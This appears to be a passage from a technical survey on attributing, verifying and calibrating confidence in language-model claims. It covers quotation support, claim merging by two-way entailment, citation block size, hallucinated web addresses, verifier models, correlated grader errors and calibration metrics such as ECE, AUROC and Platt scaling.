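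Zhang and colleagues measured how often real quotations fail to fully support the claims they are attached to. Claude Opus 5 attached a word-for-word quotation to 98.0% of its claims, but the quotations fully supported only 37.1%. GPT-5 mini had the highest rate of full support, at 78.3%. A language model judged whether the quotations supported the claims, and it agreed well with two of the researchers on a sample of 70 cases.

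Most of the shortfall came from details the quotation left out. One claim was that a patient should take low-dose aspirin from 12 weeks' gestation to reduce her risk of preeclampsia. The quotation included the dose and the purpose but not the starting week. Often the missing evidence was in the guideline sections the model had read. When another model searched those sections, the share of Claude Opus 5's claims with full support rose to 85.1%. A provenance record should therefore have room for several quotations per claim. The gap is probably narrower in a pipeline like CAMS, where the model takes each claim from a passage instead of finding quotations for an answer it is composing.

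### Merging claims from several documents

When five newspapers report the same event, the extractor produces many claims with nearly the same meaning. CAMS first turns each claim into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and groups claims whose vectors are close. It compares groups by the average similarity between their members, with a similarity threshold of 0.82.

Claims with close vectors are about the same subject, but they may still disagree. "30 killed" and "47 killed" have similar vectors because only the number differs. CAMS therefore gives each proposed merge to a second model, which judges whether one text entails another, contradicts it, or does neither. CAMS merges the claims only if each entails the other.

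Checking entailment in only one direction would treat claims that differ in detail as equivalent. For example, "The Harwick bridge opened on 4 June 1932" entails "The Harwick bridge opened in 1932", but not the reverse. If the pipeline merged them, it could write the full date and also cite a document that gives only the year. That would be a misattribution, even though the date is correct and another cited document supports it.

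Guan tested merging on 100 news topics where people had already marked matching statements. With the two-way check, 90% of the pairs that the pipeline merged were equivalent, compared with 71% without it. Guan says the check slightly lowers recall, but the published figures show the share of equivalent pairs found rising from 73% to 78%. This is odd because the check can only block merges, though blocking a bad merge early may allow a good one later. Even with the check, the pipeline misses about a fifth of equivalent pairs, which leaves some duplicates in the database. Duplicates do less harm than false merges because each one still leads to its own source.

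A merged cluster keeps the positions of all its members, so one sentence can cite several documents. It should also keep the members' individual records so that a reviewer can undo the merge. This is needed because reviewers in the neutron-scattering pilot rejected five of the seven links that a model proposed between facts in different papers.

### A drug recall, from identifier to source

Guan gives an example in which CAMS summarises several news stories about a drug recall by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). The table gives each position in tokens, counted from the start of the document.

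| Cluster | Document and position | Quotation |
|---|---|---|
| g4 | Document 1, tokens 76 to 83 | "the FDA classified the recall as Class I" |
| g4 | Document 2, tokens 203 to 210 | "regulators designated the action a Class I recall" |
| g4 | Document 5, tokens 41 to 51 | "the recall was labelled Class I, the FDA's most severe tier" |
| g9 | Document 2, tokens 318 to 328 | "the company said the impurity came from a third-party solvent supplier" |
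| g12 | Document 4, tokens 95 to 104 | "FDA investigators traced the contamination to the firm's Ohio plant" |
| g17 | Document 1, tokens 412 to 422 | "patients should not stop the medication without talking to a doctor" |

For example, the extractor found three documents claiming that the FDA classified the recall as Class I, and it copied a quotation from each. The code located the three quotations, and the pipeline merged the claims into one with the identifier g4. When the writing model ends a sentence with g4, the program looks up that identifier and gives the reader all three passages.

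The two accounts of the contamination are recorded separately as g9 and g12, and CAMS flags them as contradictory, so the summary can report both. A model that wrote its summary in one step mentioned only the supplier. It cited a 94-token passage from document 2 for the whole summary, even though the advice to patients came from document 1.

A merged citation can include passages that don't support every detail in the sentence. In the example, only document 5 says that Class I is the most severe tier, so if the writing model included that detail and cited g4, two of the three passages would not support it. Document 2 says "regulators" where the others name the FDA, so the merge probably relied on decontextualisation to supply the name. A reader who opens that passage may need the surrounding sentences to see which regulator and which recall it refers to.

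### Quoting, condensing and inferring

A reader can check a copied statement at a glance, while an inference takes some thought. Wei, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *GenProve*, therefore add the type of relation to each link. Their model ends every sentence with one or more triples, each consisting of a document, a sentence in that document, and one of three relations:

- Quotation means that the answer copies all or part of the source's wording, with only small grammatical changes.
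- Compression means that it condenses a longer passage and keeps the key information.
- Inference means that it states a conclusion that follows from the source but does not appear there.

They fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on answers with these labels, then used reinforcement learning to reward it for matching both the reference answers and their triples. GPT-4o had proposed the labels, and human experts had corrected them. The table gives another model's ratings of the links, from 0 to 5, for GenProve and for three of the 14 models that received only a prompt.

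| Model | Quotation | Compression | Inference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GenProve | 4.43 | 2.45 | 1.40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.33 | 1.09 | 0.19 |
| GLM-4.5 | 4.13 | 0.91 | 0.79 |
| GPT-5 | 2.39 | 1.97 | 0.29 |

GenProve was trained on the same kind of data as the test, so its lead over the other models is unsurprising. The drop in scores from quotation to inference is more informative, because every model shows it. Some of the drop comes from labelling, because the judge penalised a model for leaving out a relation type found in the reference answer. A model could therefore cite the right sentence, label it a compression, and still lose marks for inference.

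The label helps decide how closely to check a claim, but a pipeline shouldn't trust the model's choice of label. Code can confirm that a claim copies its source. The pipeline can treat every other claim as a possible inference and send it to a verifier or a person.

### Checking that a web address exists

A pipeline can store the address of each page it downloads, whereas a model that writes an address itself may invent one. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch, 2026) tested addresses cited by ten systems that had web search. Depending on the system, 5% to 18% of the addresses did not work, and 3% to 13% had probably never existed.

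They looked up each failed address in the Wayback Machine, a public archive of old web pages, to separate dead pages from invented ones. They classed an address as stale if the archive held a copy, since the page had once existed, and as hallucinated if it held none. The method has errors in both directions, because the archive lacks copies of some real pages, and a site may return an ordinary-looking page for an address that never existed.

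The split between hallucinated and stale addresses varied widely. In Gemini 2.5 Pro's deep-research mode, which runs many searches to write a long report, 13.3% of addresses were hallucinated and 5.2% were stale. The figures for OpenAI's equivalent were 3.5% and 6.6%. A developer can reduce stale addresses by using a fresher search index, and hallucinated ones by restricting the model to addresses the system has visited.

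Rao and colleagues also released a small program, urlhealth, that gives each address one of four labels:

| Label | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Live | The page loads normally |
| Dead | The server reports "not found", but the archive has a copy |
| Likely hallucinated | The server reports "not found", and the archive has no copy |
| Unknown | Anything else, such as a timeout or a site that blocks automated visits |

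The researchers let three models call this program while answering 435 questions and replace the addresses that failed. The share of addresses that didn't work fell from 16.0% to 0.6% for GPT-5.1, from 6.1% to 0.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and from 4.9% to 0.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. These figures may somewhat understate the remaining failures. A separate breakdown for GPT-5.1 lists 0.6% of addresses as dead and another 1.8% as likely hallucinated. Between 10% and 20% of addresses were unknown, and 11% of a sample of those were dead when the researchers opened them in a real browser, which would add one or two percentage points to the share that didn't work.

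The model also has to act on the result. A smaller model, GPT-5 nano, kept proposing addresses that the program had already flagged, sometimes for up to 14 rounds, and 7.5% of its final addresses were not live.

A pipeline that writes from recorded claims can avoid invented web addresses by copying each address from its download log. Pages may still disappear later, so the record should include the retrieval date and, where the licence allows, a stored copy of the page.

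### How much text a citation should cover

Asking a model to cite single sentences may make its citations worse, even though short quotations seem easiest to check. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are Finer Citations Always Better?*, gave four open models whole documents divided into numbered blocks of 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 or 32 sentences. The models answered questions and cited blocks by number. A model that cites larger blocks also cites more text, so the researchers compared only statements that cited a similar total number of sentences.

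They scored citations with F1, which combines citation precision and recall. Blocks of 4 to 8 sentences scored best in 12 of 16 comparisons, and larger blocks scored best in the other four. Moving from the smallest block size in each comparison to the best one raised F1 by 2% to 97%, with a median of 40%. Over all statements, the correctness of the answers changed little, by −2.3% to +4.4%.

Wang and colleagues suggest that citing single sentences separates facts that belong together. In one example, one sentence named Alberic III and a nearby sentence gave the family relationship that the answer needed. The model cited only the sentence with the name, which did not support the answer on its own.

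Part of the measured gain may come from the scoring. A block counts as relevant if any part of it is relevant, which is easier for a block of eight sentences than for a single sentence. The researchers reply that recall, which this doesn't affect, also tends to peak before the largest block size. That shows larger blocks are not always better, but it doesn't remove the advantage in precision that the scoring gives medium blocks over single sentences.

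Matching by total length may also compare statements that are not equally hard to support. In the group that cited 8 to 15 sentences, a model using single sentences cited about ten of them separately for one statement, while a model using eight-sentence blocks cited only one block. The statements with ten separate citations may have been harder to support. A more practical test avoids this comparison. The researchers chose a block size for each type of task on half the questions and applied it to the rest, and F1 rose by 16% to 30% over single sentences, a substantial gain but smaller than the largest reported figures.

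Guan replies that CAMS uses small units without breaking these connections, because its writing model cites claims to which decontextualisation has already added the missing names and dates. In the Alberic example, the claim would state both the name and the relationship. The reply is plausible, and Wang and colleagues did not test a system of this kind. Their model had to choose sentences while it wrote, whereas CAMS fixes the positions before writing begins.

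However, decontextualisation adds the missing context to the claim but not to the quotation. The passage about regulators in the recall example is still eight tokens long and names neither the drug nor the agency. Wang and colleagues often had to read beyond the shortest citations while labelling, but they did not measure how long people take to check citations of different sizes. Guan's annotators checked short passages faster than long ones. A sensible compromise is to store the short quotation for precise checking and show it highlighted within its paragraph, with a link to any earlier passage that supplied a name or date.

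## Checking whether the source supports the claim

Once a provenance record has led from a claim to a real passage, a verifier judges whether that passage supports the claim.

### Input, label and score

A verifier takes a claim and a stretch of source text, and returns a label. Checked against the engineer's report on the invented Harwick bridge, three claims would get three different labels:

| Claim | Label | Reason |
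|---|---|---|
| The Harwick bridge opened in June 1932 | Supported | The report gives the date as 4 June 1932 |
| The Harwick bridge opened in 1934 | Contradicted | The report gives a different year |
| The Harwick bridge cost £40,000 to build | Neither | The report does not mention the cost |

Most verifiers return a score, usually the probability that the model gives to "supported". *Provenance* (Sankararaman, Yasin and colleagues, 2024) turns such a score into a yes or no by setting a threshold. A higher threshold lets fewer unsupported claims through but rejects more supported ones. Developers can choose the threshold statistically, using claims already labelled as supported or unsupported. The score describes how well the claim fits the source text, unlike the confidence a model can express without a source.

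A verifier can only judge a claim that makes sense by itself. For *Verifying the Verifiers* (2025), Seo, Han and colleagues collected examples from 14 test sets and discarded about 42% of them because a language model found the statement ambiguous or impossible to verify. One was "This is not considered overpopulation." To check a quotation like the one about "regulators" in the recall example, the verifier also needs the surrounding sentences.

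### Small models and large ones

The verifiers that need the least compute are entailment models with a few hundred million parameters. They take the claim and the source text together as input and return only a label or score. Small reasoning models, with roughly 1 to 8 billion parameters, write a short chain of reasoning that a reviewer can read, then give a verdict. A builder can also prompt a large general-purpose model to do the check.

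Bergeron, Buhnila and colleagues (2025) used no human labels to train HalluGuard, a 4-billion-parameter reasoning model that checks whether a document supports a claim. They had Llama 3.3 70B write one claim for each of 86,024 web documents. Half of the claims were supported, a quarter contradicted the document, and a quarter went beyond it. A large and a very small Qwen3 model then judged each claim and gave reasons. The researchers kept only the large model's answers that matched the intended label and that two other models both preferred, then trained HalluGuard to prefer those answers to the small model's.

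Si, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *FaithLens*, compared verifiers of several kinds on 12 tests:

| Verifier | Type | Macro-F1 | Cost of 1,200 checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlignScore | Entailment model, 355M parameters | 75.6 | Not given |
| MiniCheck | Trained verifier without reasoning, 7B | 80.7 | Not given |
| FaithLens | Trained reasoning model, 8B | 86.4 | $0.1 |
| GPT-4o | Prompted large model | 76.1 | $7.3 |
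| GPT-4.1 | Prompted large model | 83.0 | $11.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 with reasoning | Prompted large model | 84.4 | $1.2 |
| GPT-5.2 | Prompted large model | 86.1 | $15.3 |

At these prices, checking 320,000 claims once, about as many as Guan published, would cost roughly $4,100 with GPT-5.2, $320 with DeepSeek and $27 with FaithLens.

The differences in accuracy are less certain than the differences in cost. OpenAI's o1 scored 76.8 in this comparison but 85.4 in Seo and colleagues' test, which drew on much of the same data. MiniCheck scored about the same in both (80.7 and 81.2), so differences in the prompts probably explain much of the gap between o1's scores. Adding nine worked examples to the prompt raised o1 to 88.7. FaithLens's small lead over the large models might disappear if those models had better prompts, or against models released since 2025.

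The test sets also contain mistakes. Seo and colleagues found 117 wrong labels and 159 ambiguous examples among 1,749. When they corrected the labels and removed the ambiguous examples, MiniCheck fell from second place to fifth. A lead of one or two points on such a test is therefore weak evidence that one checker is better than another.

Bergeron and colleagues measured HalluGuard's balanced accuracy on an uncorrected version of most of these tests. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of supported claims that a verifier accepts and the share of unsupported claims that it rejects, so guessing gives 50%. HalluGuard scored 75.7%, close to GPT-4o (75.9%) and MiniCheck (77.4%). The 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model that supplied HalluGuard's training answers scored 77.6%.

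A verifier that does well on a general benchmark may fail on other material. In *ThinknCheck*, Rao, Han and Callison-Burch (2026) trained a 1-billion-parameter reasoning model that scored 78.1% on the same benchmark, slightly above MiniCheck, though it had the advantage of training on the benchmark's development examples. On scientific claims, their model scored 64.7% and MiniCheck scored 50.0%, no better than guessing. Both were close to guessing on claims that required arithmetic. *FISCAL* (2025) reports that MiniCheck judged 58.6% of financial claims correctly, and 62.6% after training on financial examples. Anyone choosing a verifier should therefore test it on a few hundred labelled claims from their own documents.

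It is less clear how much the written reasoning helps. HalluGuard's score fell to 67.6% with its reasoning switched off, and a version of ThinknCheck trained to give only verdicts scored 57.5%. However, that version scored 21.7% on the scientific claims, far worse than guessing, which suggests another problem, such as answers in an unreadable format. Seo and colleagues found that their 8-billion-parameter verifier was about equally accurate with and without reasoning.

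### Why contradiction needs its own label

HalluGuard, FaithLens and MiniCheck put contradicted claims and claims with no support under one label. That is enough to decide whether to keep a claim, but the two faults need different remedies. If no passage supports a claim, the pipeline can search more documents or drop it. If a passage contradicts the claim, the claim may be wrong, or the sources may disagree. If the pipeline then searches only for support, it might find one document that agrees, cite it, and hide the disagreement.

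ETRACER, Chu and colleagues' system, looks for both supporting and contradicting evidence. It splits the answer and its sources into sentences and labels each pair of answer and source sentences: +1 if the source sentence supports the answer sentence, −1 if it contradicts it, and 0 if it is irrelevant. Three answer sentences and 40 source sentences produce a grid of 120 labels. If one document dates the Harwick bridge to 1932 and another to 1934, the row for an answer sentence giving 1932 contains both a +1 and a −1.

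ETRACER, which has 395 million parameters, processes the whole answer and all the source sentences together before it labels the pairs. An ordinary entailment model would classify each pair separately, and Chu and colleagues also trained a version of ETRACER that does this. The table gives F1 for each kind of evidence.

| Method | Support F1 | Contradiction F1 |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa entailment model without further training | 45.3 | 59.7 |
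| ETRACER's model, one pair at a time | 72.3 | 70.0 |
| GPT-4o with seven examples | 78.1 | 74.5 |
| Qwen3-235B with seven examples | 78.1 | 85.6 |
| ETRACER | 75.6 | 89.2 |

Reading everything together added 19 points for contradiction but only 3 for support. According to Chu and colleagues, this is because supporting and contradicting sentences often use nearly the same words, so the model can detect the difference more easily when it sees them side by side.

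Most of the contradictions in this test were artificial. The researchers found only 94 natural ones in 700 answers, so annotators wrote 3,246 more and placed them in extra documents among the sources. When the researchers shuffled the source sentences, ETRACER's contradiction score fell to 70.4, about the same as the version that sees one pair at a time. They conclude that ETRACER uses the structure of the surrounding text. It may also have learned to recognise the added documents, in which several sentences conflict with the answer. The natural contradictions are evidence against that explanation, although the test set had only 24 of them. ETRACER found 18, while the one-pair version found one.

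The labels also have to be hard for readers to miss. Readers in Chu and colleagues' user study missed almost half of the contradictions even when human annotators had correctly highlighted both kinds of evidence. A pipeline should therefore state a known contradiction in the text itself, as well as highlighting it in the source. The pipeline will still miss some contradictions. In a sample of news stories, the entailment model in Guan's pipeline detected 65% of the contradictions among the pairs it checked, and 81% of the contradictions it flagged were real.

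### Checking in both directions

A sentence can mostly match its source but add a detail that the source doesn't contain. Suppose the writing model produces "The Harwick bridge, the longest in the county, opened on 4 June 1932" and cites the engineer's report. The report gives the date but doesn't mention the bridge's length. A verifier may still give the sentence a high score because most of it matches.

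Guan's pipeline, CAMS, therefore checks every finished sentence in two directions:

1. The verifier judges whether the cited spans support the sentence as a whole.
2. The pipeline splits the sentence into single facts, and the verifier judges whether the spans support each one. This shows whether the sentence adds anything beyond the source.

The second check is there in case the verifier misses an unsupported clause when it checks the whole sentence. A perfect verifier would need only the whole-sentence check, because a source that doesn't support one clause doesn't support the sentence. The second check allows a sentence to leave out facts from the source, but not to state them more strongly, for instance by dropping a "could".

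When a sentence fails the check, CAMS looks for a better source or has the model rewrite the sentence. If two repairs don't help, it drops the sentence. In Guan's tests, checking and repairing raised citation precision from 77% to 84%, and citation recall fell from 82% to 81%.

Splitting claims does little to improve the accuracy of the verdicts. Si and colleagues had GPT-4.1 split the claims and counted a claim as supported only if every part passed. The scores of ten verifiers changed by between −0.2 and +0.5 points. The main benefit of splitting is probably that it identifies which clause to remove.

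Requiring every part of a sentence to pass also means rejecting more correct sentences. If a verifier wrongly rejects 5% of supported facts, and its errors are independent, a correct sentence with four facts fails 18.5% of the time (1 − 0.95⁴). Removing only the clause that failed keeps the rest of the sentence.

### What a verifier does to 1,000 claims

Suppose a pipeline has 1,000 claims, of which 100 are unsupported. Its verifier rejects 80 of those, but also wrongly rejects 5% of the 900 supported claims (45). This leaves 855 supported claims and 20 unsupported ones. The unsupported share falls from 10% to 2.3% (20 of 875), but the pipeline loses 45 supported claims.

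For other cases, let p be the unsupported share at the start, c the share of unsupported claims that the verifier catches, and f the share of supported claims that it wrongly rejects:

unsupported share after the check = p(1 − c) / [p(1 − c) + (1 − p)(1 − f)]

| Case, for 1,000 claims | Unsupported claims missed | Good claims lost | Unsupported share after the check | Rejections that were right |
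|---|---|---|---|---|
| The example above | 20 | 45 | 2.3% | 64% |
| Only 2% of claims unsupported at the start | 4 | 49 | 0.4% | 25% |
| Verifier catches only half of the unsupported claims | 50 | 45 | 5.5% | 53% |
| Verifier rejects 20% of the supported claims | 20 | 180 | 2.7% | 31% |
| Verifier guesses | 50 | 450 | 10% | 10% |

When unsupported claims are rare, most rejections are mistakes. If 2% of claims are unsupported, the pipeline loses about three supported claims for every unsupported one it catches, compared with about one for every two caught in the original example. A verifier with a balanced accuracy of 50% does no better than accepting or rejecting claims at random, which would remove half the claims and leave the unsupported share unchanged.

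HalluGuard's results on RAGTruth, a test set of text that models wrote from supplied documents, follow the same pattern. Of 16,311 claims, 1,266 (7.8%) were unsupported. HalluGuard caught 984 of these and missed 282, and it wrongly rejected 1,396 supported claims. Deleting every rejected claim would reduce the unsupported share to 2.0%, but 59% of the deleted claims would be supported. It therefore makes sense to search for a better passage or ask a person before deleting a rejected claim.

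### Keeping the grader apart from the verifier

A model that has selected or repaired the claims can't also measure how well the pipeline works. In the example, the verifier accepted all 875 remaining claims, including 20 that are unsupported. Grading them again with the same verifier and threshold would give an unsupported rate of zero, because the same 20 claims would pass again.

Guan uses separate models to select claims, verify sentences and grade the pipeline's output. Citation precision was 88% when measured with a scorer similar to the pipeline's own verifier, and 84% with the separate grader. Switching to the separate grader also reduced the pipeline's lead over the next-best system from 10 points to 8.

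The separate grader may still make some of the same mistakes as the verifier. Guan points out that the models were trained on overlapping sets of entailment examples, so their judgements are not statistically independent. Many off-the-shelf verifiers have the same problem. MiniCheck, FaithLens and Seo and colleagues' verifier were all trained partly on ANLI, a public entailment dataset. If they learned the same mistake from ANLI, using one to check another would not reveal it.

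Models from different companies also tend to make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg et al., 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. More accurate models shared more errors. A model used as a judge also overrated models weaker than itself, especially those from its own provider, because it marked a wrong answer as right whenever it made the same mistake.

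Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured the effect on entailment judgements. Nine models from seven families labelled 1,000 pairs of sentences, and Kohli compared their labels with the majority verdict of 100 people on each pair. This formula estimates how many independent votes a panel is worth:

effective votes = k / [1 + (k − 1)r]

Here k is the number of models and r is the average correlation between the errors of two models. With nine models and a correlation of 0.39, the panel was worth 2.2 independent votes. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, whereas independent voters of the same accuracy would have been right 99.99% of the time. All nine were wrong on 51 pairs, and on about half of those they chose "contradiction". The sample deliberately included many pairs on which people disagree, so agreement between models may be more reliable on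 clearer claims.

A different type of judge may not help either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that cheaper, specialised judging models made many of the same errors as large language models when grading text against a rubric. Passing cases from one kind of judge to the other brought only small gains.

This limits what a second verifier can add. If two verifiers each caught 80% of the 100 unsupported claims in the example, only 4 would get past both if their errors were independent, but 20 would if they missed the same ones.

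People who have not seen the verifier's verdicts can check claims more independently. In Guan's study, three annotators judged 255 claims from each of three systems and ranked the systems in the same order as the separate grader did. A builder can have people check a smaller random sample of the claims the verifier accepted. In the example, a sample of 200 would contain four or five unsupported claims, enough for a rough estimate of the remaining error rate but too few to distinguish 2% from 3%.

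## Scoring confidence in a claim

A verifier scores how well a passage supports a claim. When the model wrote the claim from memory, there is no passage to check, and even when there is one, a score of 0.9 may not mean that 90% of such claims are correct. Developers therefore use several signals, combine some of them, and test the resulting scores on claims already known to be true or false.

### Four signals

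Frequency is the share of a model's answers to a repeated question that contain the claim. The pipeline runs the same question through the model several times, with random sampling so that the answers differ, and checks each answer for the claim. A claim found in four answers out of five scores 0.8. The method assumes that guessed claims vary more from answer to answer than correct ones.

Stated confidence is the model's own estimate, given as a number or a phrase. *Claim-Level Confidence Calibration for Reliable Decision Making with Large Language Models* (Abbasli, Wang and Toyoda, 2026) converts phrases to numbers, so that "somewhat high" becomes 0.65 and "very high" becomes 1. Stated confidence takes little compute to obtain and works with any model.

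Word-probability methods use the probability a model assigns to each token as it writes. The usual score for a claim is the geometric mean of its token probabilities. Four tokens with probabilities of 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.5 give (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.5)^(1/4), or 0.78. Unusual phrasing can lower the score even if the fact is right. Many commercial services also don't reveal the probabilities. A variant called P(True) asks the model whether its answer is true and uses the probability it gives to "True" as the score.

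The fourth signal is a verifier's judgement of whether a source supports or contradicts the claim. *R2VC* (2026), a fact-checking system, compares the claim with every retrieved passage and keeps the highest probability of support and the highest probability of contradiction as separate signals. It adds a score for matching words and numbers, and later uses all three to compute a calibrated score.

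Only the verifier uses evidence from outside the model, and it estimates how well that evidence supports the claim. The other three use what the model learned in training to estimate how likely the claim is to be true. None of the four measures how often the source is right, so that needs a separate score.

### Combining frequency and verification

Abbasli and colleagues combine two signals with a weight, a, between 0 and 1:

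conf = a × frequency + (1 − a) × verification

Suppose a model answers a question about the Harwick bridge five times from memory. Three answers give the opening date as June 1932, and all five give the cost as £40,000. A verifier then checks both claims against the engineer's report, which gives the date but no cost.

| Claim | Frequency | Verification | conf with a = 0.3 | conf with a = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
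| The bridge opened in June 1932 | 0.6 | 0.97 | 0.86 | 0.67 |
| The bridge cost £40,000 to build | 1.0 | 0.05 | 0.34 | 0.81 |

With a frequency weight of 0.3, the date scores 0.3 × 0.6 + 0.7 × 0.97 = 0.86. With a weight of 0.8, the unsupported cost scores higher than the supported date. A pipeline meant to produce sourced claims should therefore give frequency little weight whenever it has a source to check.

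Abbasli and colleagues chose the weight by trying values in steps of 0.1 on labelled data. On trivia questions, the best value ranged from 0.3 for Mistral 7B to 1.0 for GPT-4o, so a weight that suits one model may not suit another. In their main experiments, "verification" meant the model's stated confidence or its word probabilities, without using any source.

### Measuring calibration error

Expected calibration error, or ECE, measures how far scores are from outcomes. The tester sorts claims into groups with similar scores, often ten, and compares each group's average score with the share of its claims that are right:

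ECE = sum over groups of (group's share of all claims) × |share right − average score|

If a pipeline scores 100 claims at 0.9 and 75 of them are right, the gap between accuracy and confidence is |0.75 − 0.9| = 0.15. With only 100 claims, the true gap could be anywhere from about 0.07 to 0.23 because of chance. If the pipeline scores another 100 claims at 0.6 and 65 of them are right, the gap for that group is 0.05. The ECE for all 200 claims is then 0.5 × 0.15 + 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.10.

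The ECE depends on how the claims are grouped. If the tester put all 200 claims in one group, the average score would be 0.75 and the share of correct claims would be 0.70. The ECE would then fall to 0.05 because the overconfident and underconfident scores partly cancel.

A low ECE also doesn't show that the scores separate right claims from wrong ones. As Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) point out in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, giving every answer a score equal to the overall accuracy produces an ECE of zero. Testers therefore report two other measures. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen right claim scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the score and the outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong),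 and lower is better. For the 200 claims:

| Scores | ECE | AUROC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 and 0.6, as the pipeline gave them | 0.10 | 0.56 | 0.220 |
| 0.70 for every claim | 0 | 0.50 | 0.210 |
| 0.75 and 0.65, matching each group | 0 | 0.56 | 0.208 |

Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, favour the Brier score over ECE in one respect, because it reaches its minimum only when the scores match the true frequencies. AUROC measures how well the scores rank correct claims above incorrect ones, which ECE does not measure, but it would not change if every score were far too high and in the same order.

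### Correcting the numbers

Temperature scaling and Platt scaling are formulas for adjusting scores that have already been computed. A developer fits them on labelled claims, then applies them to new ones. Both work on the log-odds of a score p, ln(p / (1 − p)).

Temperature scaling divides the log-odds of every score by the same number, the temperature. In the example, a temperature of 2 halves the log-odds of a 0.9 score from 2.20 to 1.10, which converts back to 0.75, the share of claims with that score that were right. But the same temperature lowers 0.6 to 0.55, although 65% of the claims scored 0.6 were right.

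Platt scaling multiplies a score's log-odds by one adjustable number and adds another. Multiplying by 0.27 and adding 0.51 turns 0.9 into 0.75 and 0.6 into 0.65, so the scores for both groups match their accuracy.

Temperature scaling never changes the order of the scores, and neither does Platt scaling when its multiplier is positive. A false claim that scored higher than a true one before the correction still does afterwards, so a pipeline needs a better signal to rank claims better. For GPT-4o on trivia, Abbasli and colleagues report an AUROC of 0.765 before scaling and after either method.

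The correction can make calibration worse. In the same test, Platt scaling raised GPT-4o's ECE from 0.090 to 0.232. Both formulas assume that new claims resemble the labelled ones, so a developer should fit them on labelled claims from the kind of documents the pipeline handles and check them on claims not used for fitting.

### A test on trivia and misconceptions

In a study published in August 2026, Abbasli and colleagues tested six models on 1,500 questions from TriviaQA, a set of factual trivia, and on half of the 817 questions in TruthfulQA, many of which rest on common misconceptions. GPT-4o mini split each answer into claims of at most 15 words. The researchers scored the claims, rescaled the scores, and compared the results with those of several other methods, including temperature scaling applied to the probability of the whole answer.

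The table gives the ECE for the four models that have results for both methods.

| Model | Trivia, claim-level | Trivia, temperature scaling | Misconceptions, claim-level | Misconceptions, temperature scaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.006 | 0.096 | 0.412 | 0.118 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.200 | 0.045 | 0.506 | 0.154 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.123 | 0.042 | 0.376 | 0.057 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.126 | 0.044 | 0.419 | 0.066 |

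The claim-level method won only one of the eight comparisons, GPT-4o on trivia, with an error of 0.006. Even there, temperature scaling was easy to beat, because GPT-4o's unscaled ECE was already 0.090. The claim-level scores also ranked answers less well, with an AUROC of 0.623 against 0.765, and had a worse Brier score (0.208 against 0.165). As with the constant score of 0.70, the averages were right but the scores were less useful for identifying wrong answers. An error as small as 0.006 is probably partly luck. The same setting gave 0.022 on the data used to choose the weight, and a hand check of 50 examples found extraction faults in up to about 12% of claims.

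GPT-4o's two claim-level results also used different signals, frequency alone (a = 1) for trivia and stated confidence alone (a = 0) for misconceptions. The misconceptions result shows that GPT-4o expressed high confidence in false claims. Abbasli and colleagues list it as a case where all the sampled answers agreed on a wrong claim, but with a = 0 agreement had no effect on the score. LMvsLM, a method that cross-examines the model over several rounds to find contradictions, reached 0.112 on the misconceptions questions, using about ten model calls per question. The claim-level method uses about six, not counting the repeated answers that frequency requires.

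The newest of the six models, DeepSeek-R1, dates from January 2025, so these figures say little about how well current models judge themselves.

### Comparing methods on long answers

Claim-level scoring is more useful for long answers. In February 2026, Bouchard and colleagues also compared scoring methods on 500 biographies and 400 texts about chemical elements, scientific laws, nerves and mountains. Five models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4o, wrote each text once and then ten more times for comparison. Gemini 2.5 Flash, one of the five, also graded all the claims against Wikipedia.

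The simplest method, claim-response entailment, scores each claim in the first text by averaging the probability that each of the other texts entails it. A graph-based method extracts claims from all the texts, links each claim to the texts that entail it, and scores claims by how central they are in the graph. The third method turns each claim into a question, has the model answer it several times, and measures whether the answers agree.

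| Method | Best AUROC, range over ten tests | Model calls to score an answer with 25 claims |
|---|---|---|
| Claim-response entailment | 0.67 to 0.79 | 11 |
| Graph-based | 0.66 to 0.80 | 31 |
| Question for each claim | 0.56 to 0.65 | 176 |

Claim-response entailment was the best method or within 0.01 of the best in all ten tests, so the extra calls for a graph added almost no benefit. Five repeated texts worked about as well as ten. Scoring whole sentences was less accurate, with a top AUROC of 0.72.

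Turning claims into questions failed partly because a small claim often leads to a bad question. For "Katherine Ryan was an actor", the pipeline might generate a question about what her profession was. She is also a comedian and a writer, so correct answers can differ.

The scores ranked claims well enough to be useful. Removing the lower-scoring half of the claims from Gemini 2.5 Flash's biographies raised the share that the model itself graded correct from 72% to about 90%. But expected calibration error (ECE) was rarely below 0.1, so developers have to rescale the scores before reading them as probabilities.

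In this comparison, stated confidence ranked claims less well than claim-response entailment but better than the question method. Results differ for newer models, at least on short answers.

### Stated confidence in newer models

In *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026) asked Claude Sonnet 5 and DeepSeek Flash 100 trivia questions and dropped one with a disputed answer. Each model answered each question and stated its confidence, rated that answer in a separate call (a form of P(True)), and then answered the question three more times.

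| Signal | DeepSeek Flash, AUROC | DeepSeek Flash, ECE | Sonnet 5, AUROC | Sonnet 5, ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.956 | 0.029 | 0.937 | 0.048 |
| P(True) | 0.920 | 0.133 | 0.959 | 0.075 |
| Agreement of three answers | 0.765 | 0.064 | 0.790 | 0.144 |
| Average of stated confidence and agreement | 0.973 | 0.032 | 0.926 | 0.075 |

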